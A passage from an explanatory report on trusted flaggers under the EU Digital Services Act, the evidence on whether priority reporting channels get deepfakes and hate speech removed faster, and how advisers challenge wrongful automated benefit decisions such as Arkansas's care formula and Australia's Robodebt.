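Three of the seven organisations interviewed had listed more fields of expertise in their applications than on their websites. That may be sensible, since a flagger can't use its priority for a kind of case it didn't foresee when it applied.

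Once the regulator awards the status, it applies across the EU to every platform that Article 22 covers, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. A German charity can therefore use it with a platform whose European headquarters is in Dublin. Article 22 doesn't set an expiry date, but Ireland gave its central bank the status for three years.

The platform must then take technical and organisational measures to give the flagger's notices priority and decide on them "without undue delay". In practice, flaggers get a form, and every platform designs its own. Meta accepts 20 web addresses at a time, according to an interviewee who used to send whole reports by email. Another platform emails a link that accepts at most ten addresses and expires after an hour, after which the flagger has to ask for a new one. A flagger who finds 200 copies of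 the same video may therefore spend much of the day splitting up the list. One platform asked an organisation for a personal phone number to open an account.

Every year the flagger must publish a report and send it to the regulator. The report counts the flagger's notices by platform, by type of content and by what the platform did, and explains how the organisation stays independent. It must not contain personal data. To write it, the flagger has to track each notice and its outcome. One interviewee described copying the time of every confirmation email into a spreadsheet.

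A flagger can lose the status. If a platform has information that a flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices, it must pass that information to the regulator that awarded the status. If the regulator sees legitimate reasons to investigate, it suspends the status during the investigation. It revokes the status if it finds that the organisation no longer meets the three conditions. The regulator can also investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint from someone else.

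Article 22 guarantees the organisation a chance to respond before revocation, but mentions no such chance before suspension. A charity could therefore lose its priority for the length of an investigation because of a mistaken complaint from a platform. The regulator must first find the complaint credible, which gives the charity some protection.

### What a trusted flagger still can't do

Under Article 9, courts and authorities can issue orders against specific items of illegal content. A trusted flagger can only send a notice, and the platform decides whether it agrees.

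The DSA also sets no deadline in hours or days for that decision. Its standard, "without undue delay", is open to interpretation, and flaggers can't easily prove a breach without knowing how long other notices take. Compliance with Britain's new 48-hour rule for intimate images is much easier to check.

A trusted flagger can report a cruel but lawful picture under the platform's rules, but the DSA doesn't require the platform to prioritise the report. Google tells trusted flaggers to send illegal content through its legal forms and gives them no priority there for breaches of its own policies. An organisation can belong to both the Priority Flagger program and the DSA system, but it has to pick the right form for each report. One interviewee found this choice difficult. The interviewee's organisation had reported content it was sure broke specific laws, and platforms replied that the content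 didn't violate their terms of service.

Small platforms don't have to give trusted flaggers priority. Article 19 exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless the Commission has designated the service as very large. Exempt platforms still have to accept notices under Article 16, but they can treat a trusted flagger's notice like anyone else's. Many forums where people swap fake nudes are presumably small enough to be exempt.

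Article 22 also applies only to "online platforms", which the DSA treats separately from search engines. A search company may help a flagger who wants a page dropped from the results for a victim's name, but Article 22 doesn't guarantee priority for that request. The article doesn't fund flaggers' work either.

### Using it against a sexual deepfake

Suppose the woman with the four AI-generated nudes lives in Lyon instead of Leeds, and the pictures are on a large social media platform. She could contact Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger whose declared fields include cyber violence against women.

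The staff would first have to decide which law the pictures break. The DSA treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or a member state's law, civil or criminal, but it doesn't itself make sharing deepfakes an offence. Since 2024, France has had a specific offence of showing the public, or even one other person, sexual content that an algorithm generated with someone's image, without the consent of the person depicted. Jahangir and colleagues report that Finland's regulator gives the unlawful sharing of private images as an example of illegal content, but the regulator's short description doesn't make clear whether a generated picture counts as private. In a country without a deepfake offence, a flagger might have to rely on data protection law, the right to one's own image, or defamation.

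The legal ground given in a notice affects how hard it is for the platform to refuse. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, a notice gives a platform actual knowledge of illegal content if a careful provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A platform that has this knowledge and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability for what its users post. Citing a clear criminal provision and stating plainly that the woman in the image didn't consent should usually be enough to establish this knowledge, but a long argument about image rights may not be.

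Article 16 says that platforms must make it easy to include four things in a notice:

1. an explanation of why the content is illegal, which here would be that the pictures are sexual, generated, of a real woman, and shared without her consent;
2. the exact web address of each picture;
3. the name and email address of whoever sends the notice;
4. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

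People who report content to a platform must give their names unless they are reporting child sexual abuse material. This is a practical reason for a charity to send the report, since the form then carries its name instead of that of the woman pictured. When the platform tells the uploader why it removed the pictures, it may reveal who complained only where strictly necessary. Even that small chance matters if her ex-partner may have made the pictures, although he would probably guess that she was behind the complaint.

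A notice needs the same four elements whoever sends it, and a victim's own notice can have the same legal effect as a charity's. A trusted flagger's notice gets priority and may explain the law better.

The platform must confirm receipt and tell the sender its decision without undue delay. It must also explain how to challenge the decision and disclose whether it used automated tools. If it leaves the pictures up, Point de Contact has at least six months to complain through the platform's internal system, where qualified staff must supervise the response. Point de Contact can also go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, which should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, and a fake nude could stay online for months while the dispute is decided. If a platform keeps rejecting a flagger's notices, the flagger can also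 complain to the regulator, as one of the interviewed organisations did.

If the platform agrees, it may still block the pictures only in France. The DSA requires a platform that removes content to tell the uploader which territory the decision covers, which implies that some removals will be local. The platform's own rules usually apply worldwide, so an organisation with both kinds of access might do better to report a deepfake as a breach of those rules, even though the DSA then gives it no right to priority.

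EU countries' laws on sexual deepfakes should soon become more alike. In May 2024 the EU adopted a directive on violence against women and domestic violence. Article 5 requires member states to criminalise faking or altering images so that a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities, and then publishing them online without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Governments have until 14 June 2027 to put this into national law, except in Denmark, which takes no part in EU criminal law of this kind. Until they do, a flagger can't rely on the directive against an uploader and has to use existing national law.

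The directive should make it much easier for flaggers to explain in a notice why an image is illegal, because they will be able to cite a specific offence in nearly any member state. Article 23 of the directive also requires member states to let their authorities issue binding orders to remove such images. The directive doesn't change Article 22 of the Digital Services Act or give anyone's notices faster handling.

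The wording leaves gaps, however. It covers images that someone has made accessible to the public, so it may not cover a fake that a man sends to one colleague. It's also debatable whether a nude in which nothing sexual happens, like the four pictures in Lyon, shows "sexually explicit activities". Member states can go further, as France already does. In those that adopt only the minimum, a trusted flagger may still need a second legal argument for the most common product of a "nudify" app.

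### Who the trusted flaggers are

There were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 EU member states on 6 November 2026, according to Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026). Sixteen months earlier, half of the member states had none (Euronews, *Web content checkers still missing from half of EU member states*, 2025). The flaggers include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, such as the financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal that report scams, but none is a police force.

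Few trusted flaggers specialise in what happened to the woman in Lyon. The Commission's public list had 71 entries in April 2026, and many organisations covered several fields. Twenty-three covered intellectual property and another 23 covered the protection of minors. Only eight, in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Romania, listed "cyber violence against women". Seventeen others listed the broader field "cyber violence", which could also cover a sexual deepfake.

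The eight do different kinds of work. HateAid supports individual victims, as does Permesso Negato, an Italian non-profit for people whose intimate images others have shared. The Greek organisation is a research foundation that runs a hotline, and the Flemish one is a human rights institute. The large share of copyright and anti-piracy organisations isn't surprising, since a trade body with paying members can more easily spare 200 hours for an application than a small victims' charity can.

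Trusted flagger status is valid across the EU, so a victim in one of the five countries without a flagger may still get help from one elsewhere. HateAid, for example, could legally send a priority notice about pictures of a woman in another member state. But its staff know German law best and might not speak her language, and a platform that accepted their argument might block the pictures only in Germany. A local charity with a voluntary channel may be more useful to her.

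### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 22 leaves much to each national regulator, and the Commission may issue guidelines where necessary. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), published on 29 May, cover how regulators should award, suspend and revoke the status, what technical steps platforms should take to prioritise notices, and what flaggers should put in their yearly reports. Those reports would be easier to compare if all flaggers counted the same things.

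The draft provides for case-by-case assessment of applicants and allows industry associations and other private bodies to qualify, as well as civil society groups. BVDW's *Trusted Flagger Guidelines* (2026), a comment from a German trade association for the digital industry, welcomes both points but objects to passages that, in its view, could add criteria for private applicants beyond the three in Article 22. The draft also advises regulators to refuse trusted flagger status to public authorities that can themselves order removals. This advice became contentious when the Commission proposed in October that the EU border agency Frontex should seek the status.

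Digital Watch's *EU launches consultation on trusted flagger guidelines under the DSA* (2026) mentions further safeguards for independence, objectivity and freedom of expression. The final guidelines won't be binding, but they will set out how the Commission interprets Article 22, and a regulator that departs from them will probably have to explain why.

The consultation closed on 10 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines in the second half of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. Jahangir still described the guidelines as a draft on 18 November. The next day the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, reported on a meeting about scams, election guidelines and a crisis protocol, without mentioning trusted flaggers. For now, applicants across the EU face the same three conditions, but each national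 regulator decides how much proof is enough.

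## Do priority channels get harmful material removed faster?

Priority channels probably bring faster answers on the large platforms. It is harder to tell whether they get more material removed, because hardly anyone has compared similar reports sent through priority and ordinary channels. Platforms publish averages for their own schemes, trusted flaggers count their own notices, and monitoring groups often use the priority channel only for items that stayed up after ordinary reports.

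### What a fair test needs

A charity that has found 200 sexual deepfakes on one platform could test its priority channel by tossing a coin for each, then reporting the heads through that channel and the tails from an ordinary account. If staff chose instead, they would tend to send the clearest cases through the priority channel, and any difference in results could come from the cases rather than the channel. The notices should also have the same wording, since a well-argued notice might succeed from any account.

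The charity also has to decide when to start counting removal time. At Sekwenz and colleagues' workshop, trusted flaggers debated whether to count from the moment they submit a notice or from the platform's acknowledgement. If a charity sends a notice on Monday, and the platform acknowledges it on Thursday and deletes the picture on Friday, the woman in the picture has waited four days, but counting from the acknowledgement gives a removal time of one day. If the platform never acknowledges the notice, that method gives no removal time at all.

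Someone other than the charity or the platform should then open the links, preferably from more than one country, since some removals are only local. Platforms also don't always say what they did. Snapchat, Roblox and Yubo sometimes reply that they have taken appropriate measures without naming them, according to the *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) by e-Enfance, a French child-protection charity that runs the national helpline 3018. The charity's staff then can't tell the victim what happened.

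### Meta's Trusted Partners

Response times varied widely among the 24 Trusted Partners in Internews' 2023 review of Meta's priority channel. After the Russian invasion of 2022, partners in Ukraine typically heard back within 24 to 72 hours. Partners in Ethiopia, where the Tigray War had killed hundreds of thousands of people, regularly waited weeks or months after reporting the same kinds of threats, incitement and disinformation. Both groups had priority, so priority alone can't explain the faster responses in Ukraine, which Internews attributed to the staff and attention Meta gave the country.

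Almost every partner interviewed had sent at least one report that received only an automated confirmation. More than a third had waited several months for a reply. Internews itself reported posts on 21 June 2022 and heard back 232 days later, on 8 February 2023. It believed the posts incited violence against LGBT people, but Meta left them up. Two partners had given up reporting.

Personal contacts at Meta also made a difference. One organisation had long received poor service when Meta changed its contact for the country in 2022. The official channel stayed the same, but the new contact understood the local context and answered WhatsApp messages late at night, and the organisation said that response times and removals improved dramatically. Meta's service was also recovering from the pandemic that year, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the organisation's account suggests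 that having a person who follows up on a report can matter more than which channel the report goes through.

A quick answer also doesn't help if it is wrong. One partner reported posts that falsely called a man a member of ISIS, including one with a doctored photograph, and Meta replied that they didn't break its rules. Meta removed the posts only after the man was murdered and the partner sent it a news article about his death.

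Meta objected that so few partners couldn't give an accurate picture of the program. That is a fair objection to judging how common the delays were from this sample, but Internews had asked Meta for overall response rates and average response times, and Meta had declined to provide them.

After a recommendation from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the company published figures in February 2025 comparing the second quarters of 2022 and 2024.

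| | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items that partners reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final reply | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent on to the team that writes the rules | over 40 | over 600 |

The median time fell by less than four hours, but that is a real improvement given that the workload quadrupled. The figures also fit the interviews better than Meta implied in its objection. One partner told Internews that most of its reports got a response within five days, but about 20% took weeks or got none. By Meta's count, 31% of cases took longer than five days in 2022 and 19% in 2024.

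The median is the time taken by the middle case, so the slowest fifth could take six days or six months without changing it. The share of slow cases fell, but the number of items in them probably rose. If slow cases contain about as many items as quick ones, roughly 3,700 items waited more than five days in the 2022 quarter and roughly 9,300 in the 2024 quarter.

The Oversight Board made its recommendation after a case from Haiti. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell that held a suspected gang member, with someone calling for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Board agreed that the video broke Meta's rules on incitement, but concluded that after such a delay Meta should have left it up as newsworthy. The median would have been the same if Meta had taken 80 days. A priority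 channel could not have shortened the 11 days before the report.

Meta measures response time from when it receives a case to when it sends a final reply. This presumably excludes reports that never reached the system, such as those from unapproved email addresses. Meta didn't publish the share of reported items it removed or how long ordinary users wait, so its figures can't show how much partners gain.

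### The same post reported twice

Those figures also end before January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and cut back automated detection of less serious violations. Later evidence comes mostly from tests on hate speech. In November and December 2025, the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH) coordinated a test in which anti-hate organisations across Europe reported more than 2,000 items to five platforms. Facebook removed 60.4% of the items they reported as ordinary users but only 35.5% of those they sent through the partner channel, according to INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026). Instagram removed 39.2% and 17.4% respectively. X removed about 53% either way, and TikTok removed slightly more of the items sent through the partner channel (66.7% against 61.6%).

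The partner channel may have received harder cases, which is more likely than Meta treating its chosen partners worse than ordinary users. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* describes how, in earlier rounds of the same exercise, groups first reported a post as ordinary users and tried again through the trusted channel if the platform ignored them.

If a group reports 100 posts, ordinary reports might get 60 of them removed. The group then sends the other 40 through its partner channel, which gets 14 removed. The partner channel's removal rate is 35%, compared with 60% for ordinary reports, even though those 14 posts would otherwise have stayed up. INACH doesn't say how many of its partner reports were second attempts, but it does say that its members used three different routes, which made the results hard to compare.

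Double reporting can also exaggerate the advantage of trusted channels. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) found that removal rates in its 2022 round were 25.4 percentage points higher for trusted channels than for ordinary users, up from 13.5 points in 2021. The Commission took this as a sign that platforms increasingly treated the two groups differently. But its annex explains that groups often used the trusted channel for posts they had already reported. A post that the platform ignored the first time would count as a failure for ordinary users and could then count as a success for the trusted channel, even though a second ordinary report might have worked as well.

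Spanish government figures raise the same doubt. Monitors notified platforms of about 2,870 items in 2024. The platforms removed 272 after an ordinary report and 738 after a trusted one. La Moncloa (2025), the Spanish government's press service, presented this as evidence that official channels work better. If the monitors first reported everything as ordinary users, platforms removed about 28% of the remaining 2,598 items after a trusted report. That would be a substantial gain, but the monitors would have had to report some of those items again as ordinary users to find out how much of it came from the trusted channel.

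Expert channels did much better in Slovakia, where more than 85% of the illegal content that the organisation digiQ reported through them in its 2025 monitoring was removed, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary notices of illegal content. TikTok assessed them in a median of half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online.

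The 41 days are hard to reconcile with INACH's test, in which Facebook assessed 72% of items within 24 hours. The reporting method may explain some of the difference, because DigiQ timed formal notices under Article 16, while INACH's members also used the ordinary report button. Every platform in INACH's test except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, often because the monitors had used the wrong channel, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026).

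It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to sexual deepfakes, which are harder to judge on sight than most slurs.

### Seven flaggers and a public database

The most direct research on trusted flagger status under the DSA is by Sekwenz and colleagues, who conclude that the status makes platforms act faster and more often. They relied on what flaggers told them, and didn't time any removals or speak to platforms or regulators. They emailed all 46 organisations on the EU's list once, on 30 October 2025, and interviewed eight people from the seven that agreed. They later held an online workshop with seven people from five of the organisations.

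The seven organisations interviewed were a reasonable share of a small field, and the last two interviews brought up no new themes. But interviews are much better at identifying the obstacles flaggers face than at measuring speed, and the accounts of speed were mixed. An organisation that reports breaches of intellectual property had a very high success rate, which it put down partly to its cases being more clear-cut than political ones. Another found platforms slow to delete accounts that only link to illegal material elsewhere. A third, which used to email Meta whole reports, now saw the items come down "bit by bit" in batches of 20. The legal channel had replaced an informal one that seemed to work better for that organisation.

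The cap can slow removals even if the platform never appears slow. Suppose one fake nude is at 100 addresses on a platform, and a charity worker has time to send one form each morning and one each afternoon, starting on Monday. The platform removes the copies listed on each form exactly 24 hours after the form arrives.

| Addresses per form | Forms needed | Last form sent | Last copy gone |
|---|---|---|---|
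| No cap | 1 | Monday morning | Tuesday morning |
| 20 | 5 | Wednesday morning | Thursday morning |
| 10 | 10 | Friday afternoon | Saturday afternoon |

The platform can report a one-day turnaround in all three cases, although the woman in the picture waits until Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday, depending on the case. A worker with a free day could send all the forms on Monday and avoid most of the delay.

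Some flaggers get around Meta's cap by typing extra addresses into a free-text box. At the workshop, they worried that these addresses might never appear in the platform's confirmations or in public records. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations, a trusted flagger since June 2025, has also encountered a form limited to ten entries, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. Lina Ehrig, who heads its digital team, thinks marketplaces should themselves stop an offer from reappearing once they have rejected it. If a platform did this for pictures, flaggers would need to report only one of the hundred addresses.

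In principle, anyone could check the flaggers' impressions against public data. The DSA requires platforms to give reasons for their moderation decisions, and the Commission collects these in a public database. Sekwenz and colleagues showed their interviewees screenshots of the entries attributed to trusted flaggers up to 5 November 2025. One interviewee, who had sent dozens of notices, thought perhaps fewer than ten were there. Another said the data didn't reflect reality.

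One interviewee suggested that platforms file these removals as breaches of their own terms of service, not as illegal content. HateAid's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the Berlin organisation's first yearly report as a trusted flagger, gives this some support. HateAid reported every item as a breach of German law. Platforms removed 271 items and told HateAid that 203 of them had broken platform rules, including 169 of the 172 removed from Facebook. This is good for victims, because those 203 items came down worldwide, while the 51 that platforms treated as illegal disappeared only in Germany. But if the database leaves out most of the removals that flaggers obtain, nobody can use it to compare their speed with anyone else's.

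### What the flaggers' yearly reports add

HateAid's report covers 420 notices between June and December 2025. E-Enfance, France's first trusted flagger, sent 1,946 notices under that status in all of 2025. The two organisations had the same legal status and dealt with the same companies, but their results differed widely.

| Removed after a notice from | HateAid | e-Enfance |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 172 of 182 (95%) | 30% |
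| Instagram | 16 of 18 (89%) | 181 of 326 (56%) |
| TikTok | 10 of 14 (71%) | 845 of 1,021 (83%) |
| X | 48 of 73 (66%) | 15 of 65 (23%) |

Facebook removed 95% of the items HateAid flagged and 30% of those e-Enfance flagged, so trusted flagger status does not largely determine the outcome. The kind of content probably explains much of the difference. Of HateAid's 182 Facebook notices, 144 concerned insults, and its examples are so crude that few moderators would hesitate to remove them. E-Enfance works for children and young adults, and about one in six of its notices concerned "fisha" accounts, which people set up to humiliate girls and women by posting their private pictures or details. Someone who doesn't know the person targeted may see nothing wrong with such an account.

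Better reporting channels did not consistently go with higher removal rates in e-Enfance's data. e-Enfance sorted platforms' channels into six levels, from a dedicated portal where flaggers can follow each notice down to no working form at all. Meta and TikTok are both at the top level, but TikTok removed 83% of what e-Enfance reported and Facebook removed 30%. Telegram offers only a dedicated form or email address, with no way to follow a notice, and removed 29 of 36 items (81%). A good portal does save staff a lot of work, which matters when each report takes them 60 to 75 minutes.

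Both organisations assessed their own performance, without an outside check. E-Enfance gives a removal rate of 70% for Google's Blogger, although 34 removals from 63 notices is 54%.

HateAid has better figures on speed than e-Enfance, which says only that some platforms take a few hours and others several weeks. Facebook dealt with 73% of HateAid's notices in under 24 hours, and removed eleven items within an hour. X was faster, sending 77% of its replies in less than an hour, but it rejected nearly a quarter of the notices it decided. Facebook was much slower in another case, taking seven days to react when the German consumer federation reported a fake animal sanctuary selling cheap shoes as handmade, according to heise online.

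The results are much worse for sexual deepfakes. HateAid sent 103 notices to pornography sites, all about deepfakes or real intimate images published without consent. The sites answered 16 notices, never replied to 86, and removed 15 items. Some sites may be small enough to be exempt from Article 22, and several had no reporting form, so HateAid had to email the operator or the hosting company.

Point de Contact, the organisation that the woman in Lyon might turn to, got 97% of the content it reported in 2025 removed. For intimate images shared without consent, the rate was only 64%, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. The average mostly reflects child protection content, which was removed in 99.88% of cases (Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*). A woman with four fake nudes should expect a rate closer to 64%.

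Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which can't be a trusted flagger, reports a removal rate of over 94%, higher than the trusted flagger's rate. It is very unlikely that legal priority causes the lower rate. The helpline may pursue the same site for longer, and the two organisations probably deal with different sites. For the same reasons, raw removal rates can't show that trusted flagger status helps.

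CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, joined YouTube's priority program in the last quarter of 2025. According to Israel National News, YouTube's removal rate for the content CyberWell tracks rose from 17.5% to 34.17%, and CyberWell attributed the increase to the partnership. But if the second figure covers the whole of 2025, YouTube made most of those decisions before CyberWell joined the program.

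### Does anyone read the notice?

Priority helps most when notices wait in a long queue for a person to review them, but some platforms may have neither a long queue nor a human reviewer. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid tested ordinary reporting, complaints and dispute settlement on five large platforms. Its English summary, *Rights without reach* (HateAid, 2025), argues that processing times on TikTok and X were so uniform that software was probably making many of the decisions, without the label that the law requires. Coded slurs that a person would easily understand often stayed online. If software rejects a notice within minutes, moving it to the front of the queue saves the victim only those minutes.

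A trusted flagger's legal argument might change the result if the form has room for it and a person reads it. According to HateAid, TikTok allows flaggers 400 characters to explain why something is illegal, and YouTube allows 200. In some cases, a platform with such a limit replied that it could not decide because the notice didn't give clear reasons. YouTube's flagger form accepts reports of whole videos and channels but not comments, so HateAid had to report comments through the same form as everyone else. HateAid appealed 13 times through the platforms' internal complaint systems and got two items removed.

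Platforms can reject valid notices. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute body under the DSA, overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech in the cases brought to it, and 58% of YouTube's (Euronews, 2026). People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the error rate across all reports is probably lower.

Outside auditors have also found fault with how platforms prioritise notices from trusted flaggers. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. In the 2024/2025 round, the rules on content moderation, including Article 22, drew the most negative opinions, according to a comparison by the consultancy KPMG. An auditor can check whether a platform has a working priority channel, but a negative opinion doesn't show how much longer victims waited for removal. The European Commission's study of May 2026 doesn't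 show this either, because interviews and existing statistics can't establish what would have happened to the same notice without priority.

The closest thing to a randomized test of priority channels varied the reason given for a report, not the status of the sender. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang, Kasper and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others more than three weeks later.

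The experiment was small, and X may behave differently now. But it compared pictures of the same kind on the same platform, and the researchers checked the outcome themselves. American copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to act, because a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from being sued. In 2024 X had no comparable reason to act on a nudity report, so moving those 25 reports to the front of the nudity queue might not have gotten the pictures removed. The same experiment with a trusted flagger's account in place of the copyright form would show what priority adds, but nobody appears to have run it.

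## Who helps people wrongly judged by an automated system?

A platform can delete a fake nude without admitting a mistake, but a benefits agency that wrongly stopped a family's payments has to admit its error and pay them. This is the main reason no priority channel exists for people wrongly judged by software. They have to appeal, complain or sue, and the other side is an agency, an employer, a lender or a police force. Someone has to examine each file, so giving one charity's clients priority would delay other people's cases. Some agencies give advisers a special phone number or a named contact, who may find a lost letter, but the agency still reviews its own decision first.

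### What an adviser does with the letter

A mother might get a letter like Tina Pearson's, stopping her Child Benefit over a trip abroad she never made. She can take it to a welfare-rights adviser, who may work for a charity, a law centre or a trade union.

The adviser has to work out whether software was involved, because the letter may not mention it. There are usually signs, such as an amount that changes although nothing in the client's life has, or an official who visited her and would have given more but said "the system" wouldn't allow it. The clearest sign is several clients bringing in the same letter in the same month.

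At this point the deadline matters more than the software. In Britain the mother usually has one month to ask the department to reconsider, and another month after its answer to appeal to a tribunal. The evidence often takes longer to arrive. Britain kept an amended version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives an agency a month to answer a request for someone's personal data and up to two more if the request is complex. So the adviser sends a short objection immediately and adds the argument later.

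Keeping the money coming is harder. Under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, the state must normally continue a recipient's services until the hearing officer decides, provided she asks for the hearing before the cut takes effect. The state may try to recover the cost if she loses. A British parent whose Child Benefit has stopped generally has to go without it while waiting for a decision. The adviser can ask for a quick decision because of hardship, look for other benefits, and write to the landlord.

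Then the adviser asks for records showing the data used in the decision, the source of each item, any score, and whether an official looked at the case before the letter went out. A personal data request should produce most of this. The adviser may need a freedom-of-information request to get the rule itself, and agencies often refuse to describe fraud checks because fraudsters could learn how to avoid them.

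Once the adviser has the records, they redo the decision on paper. The data may be wrong, as when HMRC relied on airline bookings that were never used, or may belong to another person with a similar name. The rule may be wrong even when the data are right. The program may not follow the rule the agency thinks it follows, which nobody can tell from a single letter. Or the person who filled in the form may have misread a question.

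The tribunal usually decides whether the mother qualifies for the benefit and hardly considers the quality of the software. She may win with nursery attendance records for the week of the supposed trip, without anyone understanding how the system matched her to a flight. But the same error then stays in every other file. An adviser who wants to stop it has to find other people with the same problem, and somebody has to bring a case or run a campaign about the system itself. That step took years in the three best-known examples.

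### Arkansas: the formula that cut home care

Arkansas uses Medicaid to pay attendants who help disabled and older people get out of bed, wash and eat at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state began setting the hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but software took about 60 of the answers and sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with its own number of hours. The software applied a fixed formula that did not learn from Arkansas cases, and the same answers always gave the same group.

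Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. People like her whose care had been cut began calling Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit that gives free legal help, and its lawyer Kevin De Liban tried to find out why.

The answers came out largely through litigation, and they included simple programming mistakes. According to Lecher, the software vendor had used a version of the formula that left out diabetes problems. The program also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect results, mostly too few hours. The questionnaire also caused errors. In response to a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded none for a client who was an amputee.

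An individual appeal would have been unlikely to uncover this. The nurse could not explain the result, and a hearing officer who checked the form against the formula would have found that they matched. Uncovering it took lawyers who had several clients, could demand documents and could question the people who built the system.

Seven recipients sued the state in January 2017. They said the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula until it properly adopted rules allowing it. He based the ruling on the state's failure to give adequate public notice before adopting the formula, not on the diabetes or cerebral palsy errors, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

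Lawyers choose this kind of argument because the judge does not have to decide how many hours of care a woman with cerebral palsy needs, which courts dislike doing, and because the ruling applies to everyone the formula covers. The Associated Press (2018) put that number at about 8,000 people, although only seven had sued.

The weakness is that the agency can fix a procedural fault without changing the formula. The department proposed an emergency rule, which the law allows without public notice in cases of imminent danger to health or safety, and legislators approved it within the week. Griffen suspended the rule, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience", and found the department in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes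 to two, reasoning that the department had done what the judge asked by adopting a proper rule.

An emergency rule in Arkansas can last only 120 days. A permanent one needs at least 30 days' notice and a chance for the public to comment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). Legal Aid wanted the state to let nurses use their own judgement again, but officials said this would breach the terms of the program's federal approval. In 2019 Arkansas moved to a different assessment, so Legal Aid did get rid of this formula, but the state still calculated care hours from a form.

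### Robodebt: from one debt to a royal commission

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only a total for a whole job or year. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread that total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income. If this figure was higher than what the person had declared, the government demanded money back unless the person could disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

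Here is the calculation for someone who works for half the year, earns A$26,000, and then claims benefits for the other half.

| | Earned per fortnight | Declared per fortnight | Robodebt's figure per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | No claim | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$0 | A$1,000 |

She owes nothing, but the formula makes her look as if she hid A$13,000. The formula only divides by 26 and uses no machine learning. It works for people with steady pay but goes wrong for casual workers and students, who are the most likely to move on and off benefits.

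Community legal centres dealt with these debts one at a time. If a client found her payslips, the debt was usually reduced or cancelled. In early 2017, volunteers running the website #NotMyDebt began collecting anonymous accounts. These made it hard to believe that each debt was an isolated mistake, but they could not establish what the law was.

In 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney set aside several of the debts, ruling that an average doesn't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, so other claimants could not cite them. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and continued the scheme. Individual claimants could therefore keep winning for years without affecting it.

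Victoria Legal Aid looked for a case that a federal judge would have to decide. In early 2019 it sued on behalf of a nurse named Madeleine Masterton, but officials cancelled her debt, which left little to argue about. Its next client was Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay off a debt. The government cancelled that debt too, but the question of interest on the money remained. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared the debt invalid. The decisive test case came from a state body rather than an intermediary organisation, but it followed nearly three years in which legal centres and volunteers had been finding people and recording what happened to them.

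Gordon Legal, a private law firm, brought the class action for Robodebt's victims. According to SBS, they reached a A$1.8 billion settlement in 2020, but nearly all of it, A$1.76 billion, was unlawful debts. Refunding or cancelling these debts does not compensate people for the years before that happened. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, class members received about A$112 million in payments in 2022.

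The royal commission, a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might be unlawful. None of that evidence was available when the parties settled the class action. Gordon Legal appealed that settlement in September 2024, and the Federal Court approved a new one on 23 June 2026.

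| Money agreed in the new settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation | A$475 million |
| Applicants' legal costs | up to A$13.5 million |
| Running the payment scheme | up to A$60 million |
| Total | A$548.5 million |

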